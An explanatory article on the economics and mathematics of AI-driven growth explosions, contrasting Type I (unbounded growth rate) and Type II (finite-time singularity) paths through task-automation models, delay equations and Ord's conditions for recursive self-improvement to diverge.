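# Type I and Type II growth explosions from artificial intelligence

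## What the two kinds of growth explosion are

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output, the total of the goods and services it produces, rises in a year. In the richest countries it has stayed close to constant for about 150 years. In a growth explosion, the growth rate instead keeps rising. Economists who study artificial intelligence distinguish two types. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output goes to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones defined both types in a 2017 draft of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and kept the definitions unchanged in the finished chapter, published in 2019.

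Two invented economies make the difference concrete. Both start with an output of 1 and growth of 2% a year. In the Type I economy the growth rate doubles every 25 years, whatever output does. In the Type II economy the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. (The rates compound continuously.)

| Year | Output at a steady 2% | Type I growth rate | Type I output | Type II growth rate | Type II output |
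|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 4% | 2.1 | 4% | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 5.7% | 3.7 | 8% | 4 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 7.8% | 8.0 | 100% | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 8% | 8.7 | no value | no value |
| 100 | 7.4 | 32% | about 50,000 | no value | no value |

After 25 years a statistician could not tell the two economies apart, since both are growing at 4% a year and the Type I economy is only slightly richer. But the Type II economy took 25 years to double once, and its next two doublings take 12.5 and 6.25 years. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 50 years, and output becomes infinite at year 50. The Type I economy reaches an absurd growth rate of 512% a year by year 200, but its output is still finite.

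*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts a toy model of shrinking doubling times that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, before the labels "Type I" and "Type II" were introduced. In the model, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, and the series reaches a singularity after four years.

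### Vinge, Kurzweil and the word "singularity"

Aghion and colleagues introduced the two types because writers on the future of AI were using "singularity" for both. These writers often give a date, which could mark either the start of a Type I regime or the moment of a Type II divergence. To the economists, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge appears to predict a Type II event, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity at around 2045, appears to expect a Type I event.

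The reading of Vinge is a reasonable guess. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected machines of greater than human intelligence to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which sounds like Solomonoff's shrinking intervals. But the essay contains no growth equation and no mention of infinite output. Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway", and an exponential, taken literally, is milder than either type. The date also fits badly, because Vinge was forecasting when superhuman intelligence would be invented, and would have been surprised to see it arrive before 2005 or after 2030. In the essay, "singularity" means a point where existing models of the world have to be thrown out.

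Kurzweil's singularity is more clearly Type I. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth rates "will still be finite but so extreme" that they will appear to rupture history. In the same chapter, he has the rate of technical progress doubling every decade, which is the rule of the Type I economy in the table with a shorter interval. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he told the writer Kevin Kelly that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, and not to a point of infinity. Ord adds that Kurzweil had earlier favored equations without a vertical asymptote because it seemed hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

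Ord argues that a common way of modeling self-improving AI still conflates the two types, because its equations go from exponential growth to divergence with nothing in between. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. People who use a Type II model usually think it could fit well for a while, but that some factor it leaves out will dominate before the critical date.

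### Balanced growth, capital and ideas

Both kinds of explosion break the pattern of balanced growth, in which output and capital grow at the same constant rate. The economist Nicholas Kaldor described this pattern in 1957, using American and British data that showed output per person growing at a roughly constant rate over long periods and wages taking a roughly constant share of output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the models in this field, notes that both regularities also appeared in other industrial countries and held in the decades after Kaldor wrote. In the United States, output per person grows about 2% a year, enough to double income every 35 years. One side in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk, emphasizes how little has disturbed this rate. Electricity, modern chemistry and the computer each transformed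 daily life, but their effects are hard to see on a chart of growth rates.

Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles and computers that people use to produce things. It grows when households and firms put aside part of output to build more of it, and it shrinks as it wears out:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here K is capital, Y is output, s is the saving rate (the share of output invested in new capital) and δ is depreciation (the share of capital that wears out each year). Aghion and colleagues simplify by holding s constant in all their models, but Trammell and Korinek point out that the saving rate in developed countries has been roughly constant over the past century or so.

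Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, s(Y/K) − δ. If an economy's capital is worth three years' output, its saving rate is 24% and depreciation is 5%, capital grows at 8% minus 5%, or 3% a year. With s fixed, this growth rate can keep rising only if output per unit of capital, Y/K, keeps rising. But if production needs workers and their number is fixed, saving alone lowers Y/K, because each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Growth stops once investment only replaces what wears out.

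Technology, written A, keeps Y/K from falling. It stands for the stock of ideas, such as designs, methods, recipes and software. Economists call ideas nonrival because, unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. If a country doubles its machines and its workforce, output doubles, because the new factories can use the same designs as the old ones. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles. Production with ideas therefore has increasing returns, a point that Aghion and colleagues take from Paul Romer's 1990 work.

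Increasing returns have existed for a long time without causing a growth explosion, partly because output can increase some inputs and not others. Capital and technology are accumulable factors because a richer economy can build more machines and pay for more research. The workforce and land do not grow just because output does. AI might change how much of production depends on people.

### Automation, task by task

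To model that change, Aghion and colleagues start from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks. People do a task until firms automate it, and from then on capital does it, one unit of capital replacing one unit of labor. The spinning jenny, the steam engine and the computer chip all fit this description, and the economists treat AI as the latest step in a process at least 200 years old. (Firms automate a task only when capital is plentiful enough to make the switch worthwhile. The models assume that it is.)

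Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and machines do four of them. In Zeira's model, doubling the capital stock then raises output by a factor of 2^0.4, or 32%. If machines do eight of the ten, the same doubling raises output by 74%. If they do all ten, output doubles. The exponent on capital is the fraction of tasks that are automated, and as it approaches 1, the diminishing returns that keep saving from sustaining growth gradually disappear.

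Research also consists of tasks. Aghion and colleagues mention sequencing genomes, running experiments, analyzing data and solving math problems. Capital can take over these tasks in the same way, and it then produces ideas as well as goods.

The gain from automating only some of an economy's tasks depends on how well those tasks can substitute for the rest. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about ε% more of it relative to the other. Inputs are complements if ε is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Trucks and drivers are complements. If the price of trucks halved, a trucking firm would not run twice as many per driver, because the extra trucks would sit idle. Gas and electricity for heating buildings are substitutes, at least over the years it takes to replace boilers, because either can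 heat a room.

The elasticity of substitution between inputs, ε, makes a large difference when one input grows and the other does not. In the standard formula for production with a constant elasticity, Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), K is capital, L is labor, and ε = 1/(1 − ρ). If production starts with one unit of each input and capital is multiplied by 100, output rises about 30-fold with ε at 2 and 10-fold with ε at 1, where the formula becomes the square root of K times L. With ε at ½, output does not quite double, and no amount of additional capital can raise it above 2. Aghion and colleagues call production with ε below 1 a "weak link" process, because the scarcest input limits output. They regard this as the natural case, and Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, from a variety of settings and periods, are below 1.

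### The two equations

The simplest model with automation in both places sets the elasticity to exactly 1. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Goods come from

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

and ideas come from

dA/dt = K^β S^λ A^φ.

In the goods equation, Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is labor. The exponent α is the fraction of goods tasks that firms have automated, and 1 − α is the fraction that people still do. The exponent σ is the percentage by which output rises when technology rises by 1%.

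In the idea equation, dA/dt is the amount of new technology produced per year, and S is the number of human researchers, which Aghion and colleagues hold constant along with L. The exponent λ gives the effect of adding researchers. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β gives the effect of adding capital. If research has constant returns, so that doubling both capital and researchers exactly doubles the rate of new ideas, β equals the fraction of research tasks that are automated.

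The remaining parameter is φ, the research feedback, which describes how existing technology affects further discovery. If φ is 0.5, doubling the stock of technology speeds up the production of new technology by 41%. If φ is 0, past discoveries have no effect on the pace. If φ is −1, doubling the stock halves the pace. Ideas getting harder to find means here that φ is negative. Technology's growth rate can fall even when φ is positive. With φ at 0.5, each year's research adds more technology than the last, but doubling the stock still lowers the growth rate by 29% unless capital or researchers increase. The growth rate cannot rise through technology alone unless φ is greater than 1.

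Both equations use the same K, although a computer doing research cannot also run a factory. This simplification makes little difference if each sector uses a fixed share of capital, as in Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, because a fixed share only multiplies each equation by a constant.

The equations and the rule for capital accumulation together form a loop. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, the capital produces more ideas, and the ideas raise output again. Automation strengthens this loop through both α and β. Whether the result is steady growth, a Type I explosion or a Type II explosion depends on how strongly the growth rate responds as the stocks of capital and technology grow. Aghion and colleagues find that automating all goods production causes a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving, and that automating all research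 causes a Type II explosion if φ is positive.

The Cobb-Douglas form makes partial automation look more productive than estimates of ε justify. It sets ε at 1, so a given percentage increase in capital always raises output by a substantial percentage, even if people still do half the tasks. With ε below 1, the tasks people do increasingly limit output as capital grows.

Notation also varies across the literature, and sometimes within a single paper. In the 2017 draft by Aghion and colleagues, σ is both the elasticity of substitution and the exponent on technology. In the finished chapter, β is first the fraction of automated tasks in general and later capital's exponent in research. Trammell and Korinek use σ for the elasticity, a for the exponent here called α, A for technology that makes capital more effective, and B for technology that makes labor more effective. In their model with both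 sectors, λ is the exponent on capital in research. Ord writes the idea equation with A^(1−β), so his β measures how fast ideas get harder to find and corresponds to 1 − φ. The printed chapter also has misprints, including a serious one. It introduces complementary tasks with ρ > 0, which would make them substitutes. The copy on Charles Jones's Stanford page corrects this to ρ < 0.

### Fast growth that is not an explosion

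A permanent rise to a higher constant growth rate, such as the one in Zeira's model, is neither type of explosion. In that model, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where α is the share of tasks automated and g is the rate at which technology alone raises output. Growth exceeds g because the economy invests part of the gains. If g is 1%, an economy that goes from automating a third of its tasks to automating half of them moves from 1.5% growth to 2% and stays there.

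The jump in the growth rate can be much larger. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows at 4.3% a year until robots become cheaper than workers, and at 45% a year afterwards. Output then doubles in less than two years, but this is not a growth explosion by the definitions above, because the growth rate has stopped rising.

An explosion can also take a long time to overtake steady growth. The two types describe where a growth path leads, and you can't tell much from the type about how rich people are along the way. If a third economy had joined the two in the table and grown at a constant 10% from year 0, it would have been richer than the Type I economy for about 95 years, and richer than the Type II economy until roughly four months before the singularity.

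"Explosive growth" usually refers to speed. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the phrase for growth of more than 30% a year in world output (gross world product). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use nearly the same threshold but require world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a collapse does not count. Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" by growth of 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats a strong acceleration from AI as possible but rules out a strict singularity on physical grounds.

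These thresholds do not separate the two types. Hanson's robot economy passes 30% at once but never explodes. The Type I economy in the table takes more than ninety years to reach 30%, and the Type II economy reaches it a little over three years before its output diverges. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, instead call growth explosive when it is superexponential, meaning it outpaces any constant rate in the long run. This definition excludes steady growth of 45% but can include an economy that is now growing at 3%.

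## The mathematics that separates acceleration from divergence

A single equation covers steady growth, slowing growth and the Type II explosion:

dx/dt = c·x^(1+p)

Here x is the growing quantity, such as output or technology, c is a positive constant, and p is how strongly the level of x feeds back into its growth rate. Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of c·x^p. So if p is 0.5, quadrupling the economy doubles its growth rate. If p is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and if p is −0.5, quadrupling the economy halves its growth rate.

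To solve the equation, choose units in which x starts at 1. The constant c is then the initial growth rate, g0. Moving every x to the left gives

x^(−(1+p)) dx = g0 dt

and integrating from the start to year t gives

(1 − x^(−p))/p = g0·t

which rearranges to

x(t) = (1 − p·g0·t)^(−1/p).

If p is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks steadily from 1 and reaches 0 at the date

t* = 1/(p·g0).

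A number close to 0 raised to a negative power is enormous, so x passes every finite level before t*. If p is negative, the expression in brackets grows forever and x rises only as a power of time. With p at −0.5 and initial growth of 2%, x(t) is (1 + 0.01t)², so after a century the economy is four times as large and its growth rate has fallen to 1%. At p = 0 the formula breaks down because it divides by p, but the original equation becomes dx/dt = g0·x, whose solution is the exponential e^(g0·t).

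A quicker way to find the date is to divide 1 by the growth rate, which gives 50 years at 2% a year. Under this equation, that number falls by exactly p every year, so with p at 0.5 it reaches 0, where growth is infinite, in year 100. Adding up the doubling times gives the same date. The first doubling takes 29.3 years, the second 20.7 and the third 14.6, and the infinite series sums to 100 years. The Type II economy in the earlier table has p = 1, which is why its doubling times halved and its date was year 50. Aghion and colleagues solve the same equation, with c set to 1 and the research feedback φ in place of p, in deriving their result for fully automated research.

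The date of divergence is very sensitive to p. With 2% initial growth, it is year 50 for p = 1, year 500 for p = 0.1 and year 5,000 for p = 0.01. This sensitivity affects forecasts such as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020). Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, or grows about 46% a year. Human engineers drive this growth until AI matches them and takes over its own development. Kendiukhov assumes p = 1 from then on, so divergence comes 1/0.46, or 2.2, years later. If humans start 100 times ahead, the takeover comes after 10 years and the singularity after 12, around 2030. A tenfold error in the human lead moves this date by only five years, which Kendiukhov considers a strength of the model. But if p were 0.1, the last stage would take 22 years instead of 2.2, and p can't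 be determined from processor data collected before the takeover. Kendiukhov treats the 12 years as an illustration and closer to a lower bound than a forecast.

### The integral test

There is no reason why feedback has to follow a power of x. Suppose the growth rate is any positive function g(x) of the level. The time needed to climb from x to x + dx is dx/(x·g(x)), so the time needed to climb all the way is

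t* = ∫ dx/(x·g(x)), from the starting level to infinity.

If this integral is finite, x diverges at that date; otherwise it never diverges. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states that the test is necessary and sufficient, given a mild smoothness condition on the function. Ord calls the test the blow-up condition.

In terms of doublings, the test is whether infinitely many doubling times have a finite sum. A doubling takes roughly 0.69/g years. If the growth rate is a positive power of x, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the sum is finite. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the logarithm of x, it is proportional to n after n doublings, and the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also approach zero, but their sum has no limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together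 exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms together, the next eight, and so on. The result is a Type I explosion. If the growth rate rose with the square of the logarithm, the doubling times would shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, and x would diverge.

The logarithmic case also has an exact solution. If dx/dt = k·x·log x, where log is the natural logarithm, then log x grows exponentially at rate k, and x(t) = x0^(e^(kt)), where x0 is the starting level. This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows at a constant rate, as it did in the Type I economy of the first table.

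Kendiukhov gives a sufficient condition for divergence, that dx/dt grow faster than x^(1+s) for some positive s, and notes that no single function marks the border between acceleration and divergence. Ord gives examples close to that border. If dx/dt equals x·(log x)², which grows more slowly than any such power, the solution still has a singularity. If dx/dt equals x·log x·log(log x), the solution is a triple exponential with no singularity. Adding another nested logarithm as a factor gives a quadruple exponential, and this sequence continues indefinitely. Raising the last factor of any of these functions to a power even slightly above 1 makes the solution diverge.

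### Two paths from 2% growth

Suppose two economies both start with an output of 1 and growth of 2% a year. On the Type I path, the growth rate rises 2% a year, so output in year t is e^(e^(0.02t) − 1). On the Type II path, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power p = 0.5, so output is (1 − 0.01t)^(−2), which becomes infinite at t* = 100 years.

| Year | Type I growth rate | Type I output | Type II growth rate | Type II output |
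|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.25 | 2.2% | 1.23 |
| 50 | 5.4% | 5.6 | 4% | 4 |
| 90 | 12.1% | 156 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 14.5% | 514 | 200% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 14.8% | 595 | no value | no value |

The Type I economy, which never diverges, grows faster for almost 80 years and stays larger until about year 94, so nearly everyone alive at the start would be richer on that path when they died. Over the first decade, as far ahead as most governments plan, the two economies differ by about 1%.

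Even with extremely strong feedback, x can stay small until just before it diverges. If dx/dt = e^x, the feedback is stronger than any power of x, but x is only −log(t* − t), where t* is the time of divergence. With time measured in years, x is still below 7 a thousandth of a year before t*.

The type depends on how the growth rate behaves at levels of x not yet observed, so near-term data help little in identifying it. Ord argues formally that returns measured over a finite range can neither establish nor exclude a singularity, because strong feedback over one range can make up for weak feedback over another. Suppose a capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and its growth rate goes on rising by ten percentage points a month. The capability then follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never diverges, though someone who saw only the first three months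 might well fit a curve with a vertical asymptote. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 (a 1% rise in capability raising the absolute pace of progress by more than 1%) as some evidence for an explosion, but the evidence is limited, particularly because measures of intelligence are noisy and the outcome near the border depends on tiny differences.

Randomness in growth itself also makes the inference harder. Kendiukhov added random shocks to the p = 1 equation and simulated it repeatedly, using settings that led to an explosion after 25 periods without shocks. Explosions now came after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and some runs had none in 200. Large shocks also made the divergent curve look like an ordinary exponential.

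### What a fixed delay does

So far, today's level has affected today's growth at once. Real feedback takes time, because people have to build the machines and run the experiments. The simplest way to include this is a fixed delay τ:

dx/dt = x(t−τ)^(1+p)

With any τ above zero, x cannot diverge at a finite date. Solving the equation one delay at a time shows why. During the first τ years, the rate of change of x depends only on values of x from before the start, which are known and finite. Adding up a finite rate over a finite time gives a finite x. Those values then set the rate for the next τ years, and the same argument applies to each later interval. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) describes this technique, the "method of steps", and notes that it is especially simple when the rate depends only on the delayed value, because each step is then an integral.

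*Delay Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations* (Polyanin, Sorokin and Zhurov, 2024) gives an example with p = 1. Without a delay and starting from 1, x is 1/(1 − t) and diverges at time 1. With a delay of 1, and x equal to 1 up to time 0, x is 1 + t until time 1 and (5 + t³)/3 from time 1 to time 2. It is therefore 2 at time 1, when the solution without a delay diverges. It reaches about 4.3 at time 2 and about 13.3 at time 3.

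The explosion is still Type I, because the growth rate has no ceiling. If it had one, x(t−τ) would always be at least some fixed fraction of x(t), so the growth rate, which is x(t−τ)^(1+p) divided by x(t), would be at least a fixed multiple of x(t)^p. With p positive, that multiple eventually passes any ceiling. Once growth is fast, the growth rate is multiplied by about 1 + p over each delay. With p at 0.5 and a five-year delay, it would rise by about half every five years.

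Two conditions limit this result. The first is that the present level must not be enough to cause divergence on its own. If dx/dt is x(t) times x(t−τ), there is no singularity, because x only grows exponentially within each step. If dx/dt is x(t)² times x(t−τ), there is still a singularity.

The other condition is that the minimum lag must be greater than zero. Ichida studies growth that depends on an average of all past values, with exponentially less weight on older ones. However long the average lag is, some of the feedback is immediate, and the most recent values dominate the average when x is rising steeply. In Ichida's example, where the rate of change is a power of this average, x diverges exactly when the power exceeds 1, the same threshold as with no lag. So a long average delay does not rule out a Type II explosion unless all of the feedback is delayed by at least some minimum,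 however small.

### Ord's feedback loops

Ord applies this reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In the continuous equations, only a narrow band of cases produces growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. Ord can think of one natural example. If x is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from each other, progress is proportional to x·log x. (Kurzweil had earlier given the same justification for this equation.) Ord concedes that this example alone would matter little, because growth could easily leave the band if ideas got harder to find or researchers duplicated each other's work.

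The argument changes when the feedback comes in steps. If a microphone is 30 meters from its loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI research they can last months or years, because a better training method doesn't help the next round of research until someone has trained a model with it.

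Ord therefore replaces dx/dt = f(x) with a rule that adds f(x) once per loop. No such rule can produce a singularity after a finite number of loops, because each loop adds a finite amount. When f(x) = x², for example, x diverges in continuous time but grows double exponentially with the number of loops. Kendiukhov's simulations probably contain an accidental example of this discrete updating. At the settings where growth without shocks exploded after 25 periods, the exact solution diverges after 20. Updating x only once per period would account for the difference, because x is then still below 10 at period 20 and passes 2,000 at period 25.

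How loops translate into years depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many loops fit into any period, and a singularity is impossible however much each loop achieves. If it halves with every loop, as in Solomonoff's model of computers that speed up their own development, there is no such limit. Ord's Singularity Theorem puts this as two separate requirements:

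- The generation times must have a finite sum (the "Zeno condition").
- The improvements must have an infinite sum (the "boundlessness condition").

Growth is singular if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the capability gains have an infinite one. A surplus on one condition cannot make up for a shortfall on the other. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. The generation times add up to infinity, like the doubling times in the logarithmic case, so there is no singularity despite the enormous gains. Now suppose the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. These gains are far smaller but still add up to infinity, and the loops shorten quickly enough that their total time is finite, so capability diverges after about 100 years.

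Doubling time can fall toward zero without a singularity if generation time stays fixed, as when each loop takes a year and capability grows double exponentially from loop to loop. The roboticist Hans Moravec got close to Ord's condition in work on Solomonoff's model, where he found that a singularity does not need exponential improvement. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but not n times as fast, because the loops would then take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to an infinite time.

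Ord also finds that a delay equation can produce a singularity if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough as the critical date approaches. Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is unusual in the continuous models but becomes the default when delays are included.

The strength of this argument depends on whether every important loop has a minimum length. Some loops in AI research are already very short. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the underlying model, in seconds, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. Ord argues that the short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stood still. That is plausible, but it is an engineering judgment that doesn't follow from the theorem. Ichida's result is a reason to take the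 short loops seriously, since feedback with no shortest lag can diverge even if most of it arrives late.

If the loop has a minimum length, and each loop improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop shortens and the growth rate climbs, which for a while looks like the beginning of a singularity. Once the loop is as short as it can get, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling, which could be set by the hardware, algorithms or training data and lie well below the limits of intelligence itself. Strictly, this is neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion, because its growth rate is bounded.

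The choice of measure can also create or remove a singularity. Replacing a capability score with its logarithm does neither, because if one goes to infinity at some date, so does the other. It can turn exponential growth into linear growth, though, so the label "faster than exponential" is less robust. But the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake could go to infinity at a finite date just because its reliability on those tasks reached 100%. Ord has the same worry about the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of computer tasks, and the system could still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work.

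Ord suggests that leading AI companies should have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Ruling out a singularity would not make the process safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace.

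## Automating all goods production

Suppose machines can do every task in producing goods and services, including building more machines, while people still do all the research. Doubling the number of machines then doubles the output of every task, so total output doubles as well. This holds however poorly the tasks substitute for each other. The scarcest input limits output when ε is below 1, but here every task uses an input that the economy can build more of. Workers may still help, but their contribution becomes negligible as machines multiply. What remains is

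Y = AK

Economists call this an AK model, and Aghion and colleagues use it as their example of a Type I explosion.

With this output, the equation for capital becomes dK/dt = sAK − δK, so capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Output is A times K, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

growth rate of Y = g + sA − δ

Here g is the growth rate of technology.

In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.4, the saving rate is 25% and depreciation is 5%. Ten machines then produce the equivalent of four more in a year. People consume the equivalent of three and invest the rest in one new machine. Half a machine wears out, so the stock grows by 5%. If A never changes, growth stays at 5% a year however large the stock becomes.

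An economy that needs workers can't sustain this growth. With the same saving and depreciation rates, and technology that supports 2% growth, its output per unit of capital settles at 0.28. If the ratio were 0.4, capital would grow faster than output until the ratio fell to 0.28. Under full automation, output per unit of capital equals A, so accumulating more capital doesn't lower it.

If A rises, the growth rate rises too. If technology improves by 2% a year, growth starts at 2% + 10% − 5%, or 7%. After 50 years, A is about 1.09 and growth is 24%. The table compares this case with constant technology and with technology that improves ever more slowly.

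| Year | Output growth, A constant | Output growth, A rising 2% a year | Output growth, A rising ever more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 50 | 5% | 24% | 13% |
| 100 | 5% | 71% | 18% |
| 200 | 5% | 543% | 25% |

In the middle case, output is about 1,200 times its initial level after 50 years and nearly 4 trillion times after 100. The model omits land and anything else in fixed supply, so the later rows illustrate the equation and are not a forecast.

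### Slow technical progress is enough

The last column of the table assumes that a fixed number of human researchers produce all new technology and that ideas get harder to find (φ = −1). Technology still grows at 2% a year at first, and A is 0.4 × √(1 + 0.04t) after t years. By year 200, technology is growing at only 0.2% a year, but output is growing at 25%.

This result follows from the two places where technology enters the growth formula. Its growth rate, g, adds a little to output growth directly and can fall to zero. Its level, A, determines how fast machines can produce more machines, and it keeps rising as long as discoveries continue. Trammell and Korinek note more generally that a constant population of human researchers is enough for a Type I explosion, because A still rises without bound.

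Growth would not explode if A had a ceiling. If no machine could ever build more than two machines a year, growth would level off at 45% with the same saving and depreciation rates.

### Rising wages and the price of a robot

Full automation may also come without a sudden improvement in robots. In a model that Trammell and Korinek base on Hanson's work, a robot that can replace a worker exists from the start but costs too much. Firms at first use their capital as ordinary equipment, and technical progress raises wages while the price of the robot stays the same. Eventually, buying one more robot adds more to output than spending the same money on equipment.

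Suppose the robot costs $2 million and equipment's exponent in production is one third. Firms start building robots once capital per worker passes $1 million. They then split new capital between equipment and robots. Doubling both doubles output, so the economy behaves like an AK economy. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. The argument depends on wages continuing to rise until then, and it doesn't establish when that will happen.

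### Nordhaus's substitution model

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reaches a Type I explosion without automating a list of tasks. In this model AI makes capital and labor easier to substitute for each other, until ε is above 1. The production function is

Y = ((AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where A now improves only capital, B improves only labor, and ρ = 1 − 1/ε. If ε is below 1, ρ is negative and output is zero without workers. If ε is above 1, ρ is positive, and removing every worker still leaves Y = AK. Labor is useful but no longer essential.

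The change in ε affects long-run growth even if capital never improves. Long-run growth is the lower of the rate at which capital can reproduce (sA − δ) and the growth rate of effective labor (BL) when capital and labor are complements, and the higher of the two when they are substitutes. With the numbers used above and effective labor growing at 2%, the switch to substitutes raises growth from 2% to 5%, where it stays. If A were only 0.25, capital could reproduce at 1.25% a year, and the switch would raise long-run growth from 1.25% to 2%. An explosion also requires A to keep rising. Output then approaches AK, and the growth rate rises without bound.

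How long this takes depends heavily on how far ε is above 1. Suppose capital initially earns a third of all income. For its share to reach 80%, effective capital must grow 64-fold relative to effective labor if ε is 2, but almost 33,000-fold if ε is 1.25. So if ε is only slightly above 1, the economy could look fairly normal for a long time. Wages in this model rise at an increasing rate, even as labor's share of income falls toward zero, because each worker has more and more capital to work with. Additional capital stops raising wages only if machines and workers are perfect substitutes.

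The model's main weakness is that Nordhaus assumes the change in ε and does not derive it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Young's 2025 estimate of around 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and Nordhaus's own tests did not, on balance, support an approaching explosion. But estimates from an economy in which people do many essential tasks can't show what ε will be once machines can do those tasks. In the task model, capital and labor become perfect substitutes once machines can do every task. Even before that, cheaper capital leads firms to automate more tasks, which makes capital and labor more substitutable than the tasks themselves are.

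Nordhaus also considers what happens if consumers readily replace other goods with ones that computers produce. Spending then shifts toward the sector that is improving fastest. If the capital stock grows at 3% a year and the computer goods produced per unit of capital grow at 35%, consumption growth could approach 38%. The growth rate would not rise beyond that, so this would be a large acceleration but not an explosion.

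### When the automated share approaches 100%

With Cobb-Douglas production, where ε is exactly 1, growth can explode even if full automation is never reached. If a fixed fraction α of tasks is automated, long-run growth is g/(1 − α), as in Zeira's model. With g at 1%, growth is 10% a year when people do a tenth of the tasks and 100% when they do a hundredth. Growth rises without limit as α approaches 1.

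Growth does not reach these rates as soon as firms automate the tasks. To grow at 100% a year with a saving rate of 25%, the economy would need 4.2 units of output per unit of capital, 15 times the 0.28 in the ordinary economy above. If the human share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage each year, production gradually comes to resemble Y = AK. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then approaches a constant if A is fixed and rises without bound if A keeps growing.

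This result depends on ε being 1. If tasks are complements, near-complete automation can produce ordinary growth. Aghion and colleagues work out a case in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and machines do not otherwise improve. With ε at ½, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow 2% a year. Going from no automation to 99% takes about 460 years, and growth is still about 2% at the end. People do fewer and fewer tasks, but those tasks still limit output, and labor continues to earn around two thirds of income in their simulation.

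Growth can accelerate in such an economy if technology also improves, but automation must keep pace with capital growth. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, technology improves by 2% a year and firms automate just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. The growth rate keeps rising for as long as this continues. With ε at ½, the share of tasks done by humans must fall at almost half the rate at which capital per worker grows. The share must therefore fall by close to 10% a year when capital grows by 20% a year, and by 50% when capital grows by 100%. Aghion and colleagues call this a knife-edge condition. Jones and Tonetti likewise find that growth explodes in their model only when machines take over the last weak links.

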